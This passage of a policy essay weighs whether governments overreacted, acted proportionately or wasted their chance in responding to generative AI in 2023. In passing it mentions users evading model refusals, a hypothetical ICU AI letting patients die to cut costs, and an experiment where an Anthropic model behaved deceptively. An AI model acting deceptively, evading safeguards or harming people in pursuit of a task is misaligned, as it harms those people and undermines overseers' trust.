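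The participants put off the stronger proposals. Some had suggested that governments should presume a powerful model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which is close to what Gary Marcus had wanted from the Senate. Others wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, or to test models while they were still in training. The chair's summary lists all of these for discussion at later summits, which South Korea and France would host.

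The summit commissioned one substantial piece of work, a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, to lead it. An advisory panel from the participating countries would help give it authority beyond Britain. The full version came out in January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report.

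### Two testing institutes

The British and American institutes were the main new bodies that week. Rishi Sunak's government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier in the year. The institute's first job was to prepare a process for testing the models that companies would release in 2024.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the American counterpart a day earlier. She placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the executive order had given much of the work on testing. The institute would develop standards for testing models and provide places to run the tests. Raimondo named its leaders in February 2024, and by that autumn it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major models before release.

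The two institutes needed those agreements because they had no legal right to see a model without the company's consent. They also could not stop a release. But they could hire specialists and build up experience, which gave governments a way to check some of what companies told them about their models. Both institutes have since changed their names.

### How little was binding

The table sorts the measures by their force. "Talk" here includes public promises that nobody could enforce.

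| Measure | What it required | Of whom | Legal basis | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Eight safety promises | 7 companies, later 16 | None | Talk |
| Senate forums and roadmap | Nothing | Nobody | None | Talk |
| Bletchley Declaration | Cooperation, with no fixed actions | 28 countries and the EU | None | Talk |
| Bletchley testing statement | Plans to test models and share results | 10 countries, the EU and AI developers | None | Talk |
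| State of the Science report | A review of the evidence | Bengio's writing group | British government commission | Information-gathering |
| Agency tasks in the order | Studies, guidance, hiring and internal rules | More than 50 federal bodies | President's authority over the executive branch | Mostly information-gathering; some duties on government |
| British and US safety institutes | Testing, with companies' consent | The institutes' own staff | Government decisions, without a new statute | New institutions |
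| Reporting duty in the order | Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | 0 to 15 companies, by Commerce's 2024 estimate | Defense Production Act | Binding duty to give information |

Only the reporting duty directly obliged AI developers to do something, and what it obliged them to do was answer questions.

There were also binding rules in older areas of law. The White House listed among its achievements a health-department rule on disclosing how predictive algorithms in certified medical software work, and a consumer-protection rule on software that values homes. Both rules bound companies, but they covered particular uses of AI, as IBM's Christina Montgomery had recommended in May, and had little to do with the dangers of future frontier models.

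China and the United States also took much stronger measures in these months. China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August, made companies responsible for what their public chatbots produced. They also required many of them to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. On 17 October the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips, which limited what Nvidia could sell to China. Governments were therefore willing to impose binding rules on AI companies in 2023 when the aim was to control public information or hold back a rival. The EU's AI Act, which would place binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, was still under negotiation when the Bletchley summit ended.

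## The view that governments overreacted

Before most of the 2023 measures existed, some critics already thought governments were overreacting to ChatGPT. Many of them worked at American think tanks that favour light regulation. The critics argued that the alarm was exaggerated and, separately, that laws written during an alarm tend to be bad even when the danger is real.

### The tech panic cycle

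In May 2023, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told policymakers to "hit pause" on any new law aimed at generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or music on request. Their paper, *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, argued that fear of a new technology follows a four-stage cycle.

In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology, and critics who cannot yet point to any misuse warn of imaginary harms. In "Rising Panic", politicians repeat the warnings in hearings and draft laws, threatened industries join in, and journalists compete for the most alarming headline. "Deflating Fears" begins when people use the technology and find that many of the warnings were wrong. By "Moving On", the technology has become ordinary and the critics have turned to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative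 AI in Rising Panic and expected the alarm to grow. They wanted governments to wait until the last stage to write new laws, and then to target harms that had occurred.

People who held this view cited printed books, recorded sound and film as precedents. Newspapers blamed novels for suicides and murders in the nineteenth century, and jazz for both in the 1920s. In 1916 Britain's home secretary, Herbert Samuel, said that films were causing much of a rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, as home secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema probably prevented more crime than it caused.

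Grady and Castro found similar exaggeration in 2023. According to one headline, OpenAI's software would affect 80% of American workers' jobs, but the underlying research estimated that about 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected. US Senator Christopher Murphy claimed that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself chemistry.

The history is a good reason not to trust headlines, but Grady and Castro chose only technologies whose critics turned out to be mostly wrong. They left out cases such as asbestos and leaded petrol, where early warnings were right and governments acted too late, so their sample cannot show how often alarms are false. Even in their sample, fear did not always fade by itself. The American musicians' union banned its members from making records in 1942, and gave up the ban in return for royalties.

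The advice to wait is also hard to follow, because a government can recognise the last stage only after the danger has failed to appear. If the danger is real, that stage never comes, and the government legislates only after the harm has occurred.

### Rules, innovation and China

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has persistently made the economic case for this view. He responded to Executive Order 14110 the day Biden signed it, in the institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*. He conceded that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive law soon, and he welcomed the order's plans to make it easier for skilled immigrants to get visas.

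Thierer worried about how agencies would use the order. He thought they could gradually turn the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary guide to managing AI risks into a "back-door regulatory regime". They could also write conditions into federal contracts. Companies might then need "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" before launching a product. In testimony for the R Street Institute in March 2024, he said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

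Critics also raised a constitutional objection, which would hold even if the order's burdens were small. Chilson (2024), speaking for the Abundance Institute, told a House committee that the order's worst feature was that Biden had imposed new burdens without authorisation from Congress. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also placed the order at "the outer bounds of existing statutory authorities".

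In April 2025, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that DeepSeek's R1 was a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. He doubted that export controls could hold China back, and argued that the United States had to innovate faster. He warned that China would win if "fear-based policies" got in the way.

Six weeks later, in *Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer (2025) said that American developers were caught between European regulation and more than 1,000 AI bills introduced at home that year. He asked the committee to imagine someone starting a company in a dorm room and facing hundreds of different definitions, reporting duties and threats of liability. A large firm can hire lawyers to handle these requirements. He quoted the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful" in his September testimony, *Adam Thierer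 Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*.

He proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI rules. He pointed out that Congress had barred discriminatory taxes on internet commerce in 1998 and had held back regulation of commercial human spaceflight in 2004. Laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products would continue to protect consumers. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a tax and spending bill. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Democrats feared it would harm consumers. The Senate removed it in July 2025.

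Existing law deals well with some harms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* gives the example of a property developer who uses AI to screen out home buyers because of a protected characteristic. The victims can sue without a special law on AI. But courts mostly act after the damage. That works poorly for the dangers that most worried the signatories of the extinction statement, since no lawsuit could make up for an engineered pandemic.

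The argument about China is weaker as a criticism of the 2023 measures. Thierer quotes David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who said that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies". But the order required developers to do little more than answer questions, so it can hardly be the reason DeepSeek caught up. R1 is better evidence about the harm future rules could do, because a delay of a few months matters more when the American lead is small.

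Thierer had been calling for a learning-period moratorium since at least May 2024, eight months before R1. He then used R1 to argue for it, much as the senators at Altman's hearing had used a new surprise to argue for their own older proposals.

### Why the early internet had it easier

Thierer's model of good policy is the American approach to the internet in the 1990s. In his April 2024 lecture *Generative AI Is Doomed*, Santa Clara University law professor Eric Goldman asked why legislators had not repeated that approach and offered four explanations (Goldman, 2024).

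Science fiction had shown murderous AI for decades but seldom anything like the internet, so people had learned to fear AI but not the internet. The public was optimistic about technology in the 1990s and angry with large technology companies by 2022. Partisans had also become quick to accuse any new medium of political bias. Finally, the internet had few powerful incumbents in its early years, whereas OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion. Goldman argued that rich incumbents often accept regulation, or even ask for it, because new competitors cannot afford to comply. He interpreted OpenAI's calls for regulation this way, as the International Center for Law & Economics had after Altman's testimony.

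The early internet also had more legal protection. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which generally shields websites from liability for what other people post on them and discouraged states from writing their own rules. A year later the Supreme Court gave online speech the strongest constitutional protection. Generative AI had no equivalent of Section 230, and Goldman doubted that the courts would protect it as strongly. He predicted a "regulatory tsunami" that might wipe the technology out. State legislators had introduced more than 400 AI bills in the first 38 days of 2024, six times as many as in the same period of 2023.

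The prediction was wrong, at least in that form, because developers released stronger models throughout 2024 and 2025, including o1 and o3. A count of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, since many bills never pass, as Goldman acknowledged. His explanations are more convincing as an account of why legislators were so ready to act, but they do not show that the approach of the 1990s was right. Goldman thinks that approach produced the modern internet, but several senators in May 2023 thought it had left social media unregulated until it was too late, and CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* describes the same regret among lawmakers.

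### How alarm spreads

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give a more general theory of exaggerated fear in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and add two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what they expect others to approve of, whatever they privately think. An *availability cascade* combines the two, and each person who repeats a claim makes it more familiar and therefore more plausible to the next. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies and officials who set off such cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

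AI had caused no famous disaster by 2023, but as Goldman and Thierer both point out, films had supplied vivid examples of one. The extinction statement also resembles a deliberate attempt to start a cascade, because the Center for AI Safety meant it to encourage other worried researchers to speak up. But if researchers had been hiding their fears to avoid ridicule, reputational pressure had caused their earlier silence, and the statement corrected it. The theory explains how a belief spreads but does not show whether the belief is true.

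Kuran and Sunstein write that such campaigns often help by drawing attention to long-neglected problems, and they count the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades. They propose several ways to guard against harmful cascades, including peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a public database of scientific information on risks, and more protection for civil servants from sudden public demands. The testing institutes and the scientific report that came out of the Bletchley summit have a similar purpose, and they were among the main results of the 2023 alarm.

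Sunstein (2005) adds in *Precautions against What* that every precaution creates new risks, and that the availability heuristic affects which risks people notice. A safety rule might delay a useful medicine, and nobody will know who would have taken it. The heuristic also applies to the fear of falling behind China, which became much more vivid after R1's release.

### Laws passed in a crisis

The fullest defence of the claim that alarm produces bad law comes from work on financial regulation. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano describes an "Iron Law" by which Congress passes major financial laws during crises, when it knows little about what went wrong, and so adopts ready-made proposals that often fit the problem badly. These flawed laws are hard to repeal because the American system gives opponents of any change many chances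 to block it.

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* uses Kingdon's theory to explain the pattern and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to illustrate it. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress required auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. It took the provision from a 1991 banking law without studying whether it suited every kind of public company. Congress needed eight years to add an exemption, which covered only the smallest firms.

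Romano does not think patience and expertise are enough. Central bankers spent years working on the Basel accords, usually with little press attention. She argues that these international rules on how much capital banks must hold made the 2008 financial crisis worse by encouraging banks everywhere to buy the same mortgage assets. Regulators cannot predict how a fast-changing industry will respond to their rules. If that is also true of AI, the pause Grady and Castro recommended would not solve the problem.

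Her remedy is a *sunset clause*, under which a law expires after five or six years unless Congress passes it again. The law would set out how to judge its results, independent experts would review it, and Congress would have to vote on a set timetable. As evidence, she cites the 35 American states that adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the 1970s. The evaluations were mostly favourable, though few and largely qualitative. Romano and Levin later argued for sunset clauses in a scientific journal, in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy* (2021).

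John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks Romano has the danger backwards, because if Congress had to wait for calm, investors might never get a law. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) points out that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while banks are few, rich and well organised, so in ordinary times the banks win. A crisis makes it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organise the investors, and for a short time they can win. Then attention fades, agencies weaken the rules, and legislators begin to undo them. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws have flaws, but says these usually disappear quickly in the second half of the cycle. Coffee (2018) wrote that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the 2008 crisis, had met pushback from the start.

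Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby for investors in quiet times too, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself by saying both that industry captures the agencies and that the agencies correct bad laws. The two claims are compatible if lobbyists weaken good and bad provisions alike, but then nobody should rely on lobbyists to remove only the bad ones.

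Coffee's account fits AI policy in Washington quite well. The people a dangerous model might harm are even more scattered than investors, and no union or consumer group had a witness at the Senate's six oversight hearings. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months, which looks more like Coffee's curve than Romano's permanent law. But Romano wrote about statutes, and Congress passed none on the safety of frontier models. The EU's AI Act is a better test of her theory because it is much harder to repeal than an executive order.

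### What the overreaction would have been

Most American measures of 2023 were promises, studies or instructions to officials, so it is not obvious what the overreaction was. Thierer described Biden's order as extremely ambitious, but a lawyer at Foley & Lardner who read that description was struck by how little the order contained. To him it felt like "the creation of a study group charged with forming a committee". Maor's definition of overreaction requires real costs, but the paperwork under the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule would have been trivial for firms that could afford to train the models it covered.

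Critics have better examples in Italy and the EU. Italy's block on ChatGPT cut off a whole country, and Grady and Castro report that the Italian government itself called it unnecessary. However, the regulator was enforcing an existing privacy law, and Thierer and others want governments to rely on existing law. In the EU, according to Goldman, the near-final AI Act of 2022 was written without generative AI in mind, and the drafters had to scramble to add it. The resulting duties are binding. Their use of compute thresholds, which the policy analyst Dean Ball has criticised, is more a question of whether the duties suit the problem than of whether they go too far.

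Colorado is perhaps the clearest American case. Governor Jared Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 while warning that it would create a complex compliance regime. A year later he called for a special legislative session to address the law's problems, and for Congress to override it. This is close to what Romano describes, although it was a state law and did not mainly concern the frontier models that had caused the alarm.

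Thierer's prediction about the executive order would have been right if agencies had made voluntary guidance a condition for releasing a model. They had not done so when Trump revoked the order, but the revocation cut short the time they had to do it. For Europe and the states, the most useful evidence would be products that companies delayed or withdrew because of a particular rule, and small firms that closed because they could not afford to comply. Researchers would have to separate those closures from ones caused by the high price of computing power. A provision that legislators agree is faulty but cannot remove would support Romano's view.

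If the harms feared from AI in 2023 never appeared, that would not by itself show that governments overreacted, because a policy can be proportionate to a risk that does not materialise. Harm from regulation is also hard to observe because, as Goldman says of early regulation, "we'll never know what could have been". But when a company releases a model in the United States and releases the same model in Europe only months later, citing a European rule as the reason, the delay is a measurable harm.

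## The view that the response was a proportionate first step

The 2023 measures required very little of AI companies, and their defenders say this was deliberate. Governments did not yet know how dangerous the new models were or how to test them. On this view, they were right to gather information and build expertise first, and to wait to impose heavy duties on companies until they knew which were needed.

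In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given six days before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023) said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework", so his government had put £100 million into the taskforce that preceded the AI Safety Institute.

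Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak's premise was "overly bleak". In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he pointed to years of research on how AI works and how it affects people. That is a fair reply for harms such as biased decisions, but researchers knew much less about whether a future model could help someone build a weapon. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) uses the EU's AI Act to argue that regulators and companies work out what an abstract legal requirement means partly by having to apply it. If so, a government that puts off legislating until it understands AI loses one way of learning about it.

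### Three problems and three building blocks

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a detailed plan for regulating in stages. The 24 researchers who wrote it, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not all endorse every claim. They did not think the models then in use posed severe risks to public safety, but thought the next generation might. They named three problems.

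Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, a problem known as *unexpected capabilities*. Models' average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Some appear only after release, as when users discovered that models solve problems much better when told to reason step by step.

*Deployment safety* is the problem of preventing harm once people are using a model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. The same request can also be innocent or malicious, depending on circumstances the developer cannot see.

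*Proliferation* means that dangerous abilities can spread quickly. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running one was cheap. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular uses of AI, such as those IBM had recommended to the Senate, would not cover some of the worst risks. They proposed three building blocks for regulating the models themselves: safety standards, visibility for regulators, and ways to make companies comply.

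Governments could start on standards and visibility immediately. The options for compliance were voluntary certification, a supervisor that could fine companies, and licences for releasing or even training a model. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but they thought that licensing the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the risk, and that "premature government action" could lock in bad rules.

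### What the 2023 measures supplied

| Building block | What governments supplied in 2023 | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Work on testing guidance; two institutes to develop tests; company promises to red-team | Agreed tests, and a duty to pass them |
| Visibility for regulators | Compulsory reports on large training runs, security and test results; access to some models by agreement | Compulsory outside audits; protection for whistleblowers |
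| Compliance | Penalties for refusing to report | Penalties for releasing an unsafe model; a supervisor; licences |

Governments made a good start on visibility, began work on standards and did almost nothing about compliance. Tests and reports could help them discover unexpected capabilities but were much less useful against proliferation. A company had to tell the US government how it protected its model weights, but it did not have to protect them well and was free to publish them. Learning first is a risky way to deal with proliferation, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

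Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, described the American measures as layers. In June, he told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the voluntary commitments had come first and that the executive order had added compulsory reports. The US safety institute would publish testing guidance in July, and the Commerce Department would base its questions to companies on that guidance. Buchanan also acknowledged that the administration could not force companies to tell the public where they got their training data, and said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question".

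In a March 2025 *New York Times* interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, Buchanan said that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. The interviewer, Ezra Klein, pressed him on how little the administration had done. Officials expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years, yet their measures were all voluntary except a request for safety data. Buchanan replied that "intellectual humility" was a good reason not to have a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and that the safety institute was meant to prepare the next team, whoever they were.

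As a former official, Buchanan has an obvious motive to describe small measures as the beginning of something larger. But he did not invent the sequence to excuse the result, because he had described it nine months earlier, before the presidential election. Dean Ball, the lead writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, reasons similarly. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he favoured "robust" measures that governments are unlikely to regret, however the technology develops.

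### What a cheap warning is worth

The *value of information* is what a decision-maker gains by learning something before choosing. It is positive only if the information could change the choice. The Commerce Department listed some of the choices its reports would inform in its Federal Register notice, including which models were secure enough for defence products and whether the government should invest in protection against dangerous ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that a report of a new biological capability could also lead government specialists to propose more tests or new rules.

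A reporting duty can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that the next generation of models will do $100 billion of damage. A licensing system would prevent the damage but cost $10 billion. A reporting duty would cost $100 million and reveal, in time, whether the danger was real.

| Policy | Calculation, in billions of dollars | Expected cost |
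|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5% × 100 | 5.0 |
| License now | 10 | 10.0 |
| Require reports, then license only if they reveal danger | 0.1 + (5% × 10) | 0.6 |
| The same, but reports reveal only half of real dangers | 0.1 + (2.5% × 10) + (2.5% × 100) | 2.85 |

Without reports, the government should do nothing, because licensing costs more on average than the damage it would prevent. Fully reliable reports would let it license only in the 5% of cases where the models are dangerous, preventing the damage there and saving the cost of licensing in the other 95%. At these costs, the reporting duty would be worth having if the chance of danger were above about one in 900. Reports that missed half of all dangers would still be much better than none.

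The actual reporting duty was probably far cheaper than $100 million, since Commerce estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year. The department expected to cover only "well-resourced technology companies", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, nonetheless objected that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects and miss some high-performing models. Missing models is the more serious problem here, because governments get no warning about a model that nobody reports. The collected information could also be stolen, so Anderljung and colleagues advised governments to ask only for what they clearly needed.

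Somebody in government also has to understand the reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues wanted the agencies that received them to have technical skill, good security, independence and the legal authority to respond. They called this combination a new "muscle" that would take significant time and talent to develop. This is a good argument for founding the testing institutes early, since a government cannot assemble a team of experts within a week of a warning.

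The example assumes that the warning arrives in time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that when harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from delay can compound, while the burdens of acting early only add up. Lockdowns, for instance, work best at the start of a pandemic, when officials know least about the disease. Regulators may therefore have to act on interim test results instead of waiting for complete ones.

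*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a related conclusion using a formal model in which a regulator does not know how a developer will learn about a technology's risks. Light rules work well at first because they leave the developer free to respond to bad news. But the regulator also needs a hard limit. Without one, an optimistic developer may continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop, and in the model there is no bound on how bad the outcome can be. The American and British measures of 2023 set light rules but no hard limit.

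### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses three main historical cases to argue for acting early, on the grounds that early choices have lasting effects and that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". The report came from a study of how the state should govern AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts to lead in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

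Engineers designed the internet's basic rules for a small community of trusted users. Researchers were calling for better security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. By the time the internet became a commercial product, many of its weaknesses were too deeply embedded to remove. The case is meant to show that safety is easier to build in at the start.

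Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to make the science look uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Oil companies likewise forecast global warming accurately in private while stressing uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose what they know about risks, and that outsiders should check it. They also use climate change to argue that governments can act on forecasts. Britain's Stern Review estimated that ignoring climate change would cost at least 5% of economic output a year, compared with 1% for cutting emissions.

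Their recommendations would mostly produce evidence, through published safety information, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harm. These measures fit the idea of a first step, but they would give the public much more information than the 2023 reporting duty did, because Commerce kept companies' reports confidential.

Bommasani and colleagues say their analogies to tobacco and oil companies are not meant to suggest that AI companies have the same motives, and they note that many AI developers already publish safety frameworks. Some people who commented on the draft thought this difference deserved more weight. AI developers can also test a model in isolation and control its release better than the internet's designers could control their network. Bommasani and colleagues are also "uncertain" whether the people who predict the most extreme risks are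 right.

The three cases are also a selective sample, since the early warnings were correct in all of them. Grady and Castro, who wanted governments to wait, likewise chose technologies whose critics were mostly wrong. The two lists show that governments can err by waiting or by acting too soon, but not which mistake is more likely with AI. Tobacco is an especially poor guide to acting under uncertainty, because the evidence was already strong by 1966. The internet and climate cases are closer to what governments faced in 2023.

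### If nobody takes the second step

A warning is useless if nobody acts on it. If the government in the numerical example had only a one-in-five chance of responding to a reliable report, the expected cost would be $4.2 billion, not much less than the $5 billion cost of doing nothing. The reporting duty would still be worth its cost, but it would lose about four-fifths of its net benefit.

Buchanan's foundation depended on successors who wanted to build on it. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued his own, which effectively ended the testing requirements. In 2026 the same administration turned back towards safety standards. Officials considered Anthropic's Mythos model a national-security risk because it had become so good at developing cyberattacks, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand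 access from about 50 companies to 120.

This episode partly supports the people who designed the 2023 measures, since new information about a model changed the government's mind about a costly intervention. But by then the government had cancelled the reporting requirement meant to supply such information. The testing institutes survived under new names, and even the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks governments wasted much of the time they had, praises them.

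A weak first step can also block a stronger one. Federal tobacco rules overrode tougher action by the states, and the industry had lobbied for the mild 1966 warning label instead of something stronger. The American measures of 2023, by contrast, left states free to pass their own AI laws. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans proposed in 2025 would have been much closer to the tobacco case.

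Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, think voluntary rules are useful for trying out ideas but insufficient by themselves. They want binding minimum standards that regulators revise as they learn, which would make governments depend less on a second step. In the United States, though, such standards would probably have required a new law from Congress, which Biden could not pass alone.

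### False assurance

Light measures can do harm if people believe they are stronger than they are. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that shallow audits could create "a sense of false assurance", and said that outside testers needed expertise, enough time and proper access to the model. Suppose, in the numerical example, that the reports miss half of all dangers and a clean report leads everyone to relax other precautions, so that a missed danger does $200 billion of damage instead of $100 billion. The expected cost rises to $5.35 billion, which is worse than having no reports.

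Some official statements did encourage too much confidence. Sunak told the British people they "should have peace of mind" because their government was developing the most advanced protections in the world, but its new institute would have no power to obtain a model or stop a release. Buchanan said the executive order made sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", but at that point the order clearly required them only to report tests they had chosen to run.

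## The view that the window was wasted

Other critics accept that ChatGPT gave governments a rare chance to act and think they wasted it, but disagree about what went wrong. Campaigners for a pause in AI development think governments did far too little about a danger that experts had compared to nuclear war. Some academics and advocacy groups think large technology companies used the excitement to shape policy in their own favour. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates demanded binding rules too soon and made later ones harder to get.

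### Promises to prevent extinction

Seven weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, their companies made unenforceable safety promises at the White House. Governments have binding rules for the other two dangers in the statement, pandemics and nuclear war. Countries have a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks, and international inspectors check nuclear plants. No government imposed the moratorium the Future of Life Institute had asked for. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) also compared the extinction statement with Congress's record, and thought regulating such a technology should have been "a no-brainer".

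The argument does not depend on extinction being likely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, and a questionnaire for AI companies seems an inadequate response to that risk. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined apocalypse. The argument is persuasive only if there is some evidence for the probability, and in 2023 that evidence was mostly expert judgement.

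To show that governments underreacted in Maor's sense, the campaigners must also identify a better policy that governments could have adopted. Senator Blumenthal dismissed a pause at both the first and second hearings of his subcommittee. At the second, Leach records, he compared the AI industry to a gold rush with very few law enforcers around. If he was right, a pause was never available to governments, so they did not waste a chance to adopt one.

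Holly Elmore thinks campaigners can change what politicians consider possible, but only by persuading people before the next shock. She left another field after seeing ChatGPT and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of more capable frontier models. In *Regulation cannot be written in blood alone* (2025), she criticises colleagues who hope for a "warning shot", a smaller AI disaster that would frighten governments into preventing a larger one.

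Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive-care equipment and lets several thousand patients die because it calculates that this will minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT served as a warning to her because she had long followed the debate over whether machines could master language. In a later experiment, an Anthropic model behaved deceptively. She thinks safety researchers wasted that warning by arguing over whether it was the sign they had been waiting for.

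Her own conversion is a single, unusual case, but her last condition helps to explain 2023. Millions of people were surprised, yet they heard no agreed answer about what to do. Even the three witnesses at Altman's first Senate hearing wanted different things. A reader commented on the essay that the practical lesson was to keep finished proposals ready for the next window and avoid using up credibility before it opens. Elmore agreed, but replied that nobody can use a window without a movement already in place.

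It is less clear what such a movement should tell people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that public concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. PauseAI's position is compatible with this argument, since Elmore presents a pause as a response to deepfakes and misuse as well as to AI that escapes human control.

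### Chernobyl, the ozone layer and Covid-19

Past disasters mostly support Elmore's emphasis on preparation. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning each other of nuclear accidents and one on emergency help. They could move so fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts, treaty drafters and the Soviet Union as a member. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding action plan.

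Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers fought regulation for the next decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which has since removed about 98% of the damaging substances. By 1987 the UN's environment programme had built a framework for negotiation, and the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. The negotiators also designed the treaty to start with modest limits and tighten them later.

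Covid-19 killed far more people than either, and an experienced institution, the World Health Organization, already existed to organise a response. But its members wanted different things. Rich countries had competed for vaccines, and governments disagreed about where the virus came from. The members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty but did not adopt one until 2025. The treaty has no means of enforcement, and the United States is not taking part.

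ChatGPT was a much less promising start for a treaty than Chernobyl or the ozone hole. It had caused no disaster that crossed a border. No international body had both the technical staff to draft rules for AI and the trust of Washington and Beijing. Governments could require substitutes for ozone-destroying gases, but there was no proven safety method they could require for AI. A few famous cases cannot show how often shocks lead to treaties, but these suggest that a binding worldwide pause was out of reach in 2023, however frightened people were.

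The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is a closer parallel, because it caused great alarm but no immediate deaths. About 140,000 people left their homes. No treaty followed, but American regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning, and the nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. After Chernobyl, that institute became the model for a worldwide association of reactor operators. So a scare without victims can lead to national rules and to an institution that proves useful after the next accident. In 2023 the United States got an institution but very few rules, and the charge that the response was weak is more convincing about national rules than about a treaty.

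### Companies in all three streams

In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) attribute the outcome to who had power when the window opened. They treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event that concentrated more power in the largest technology companies. They argue that the same few companies now work in all three of Kingdon's streams (problems, solutions and politics), so the streams are no longer independent.

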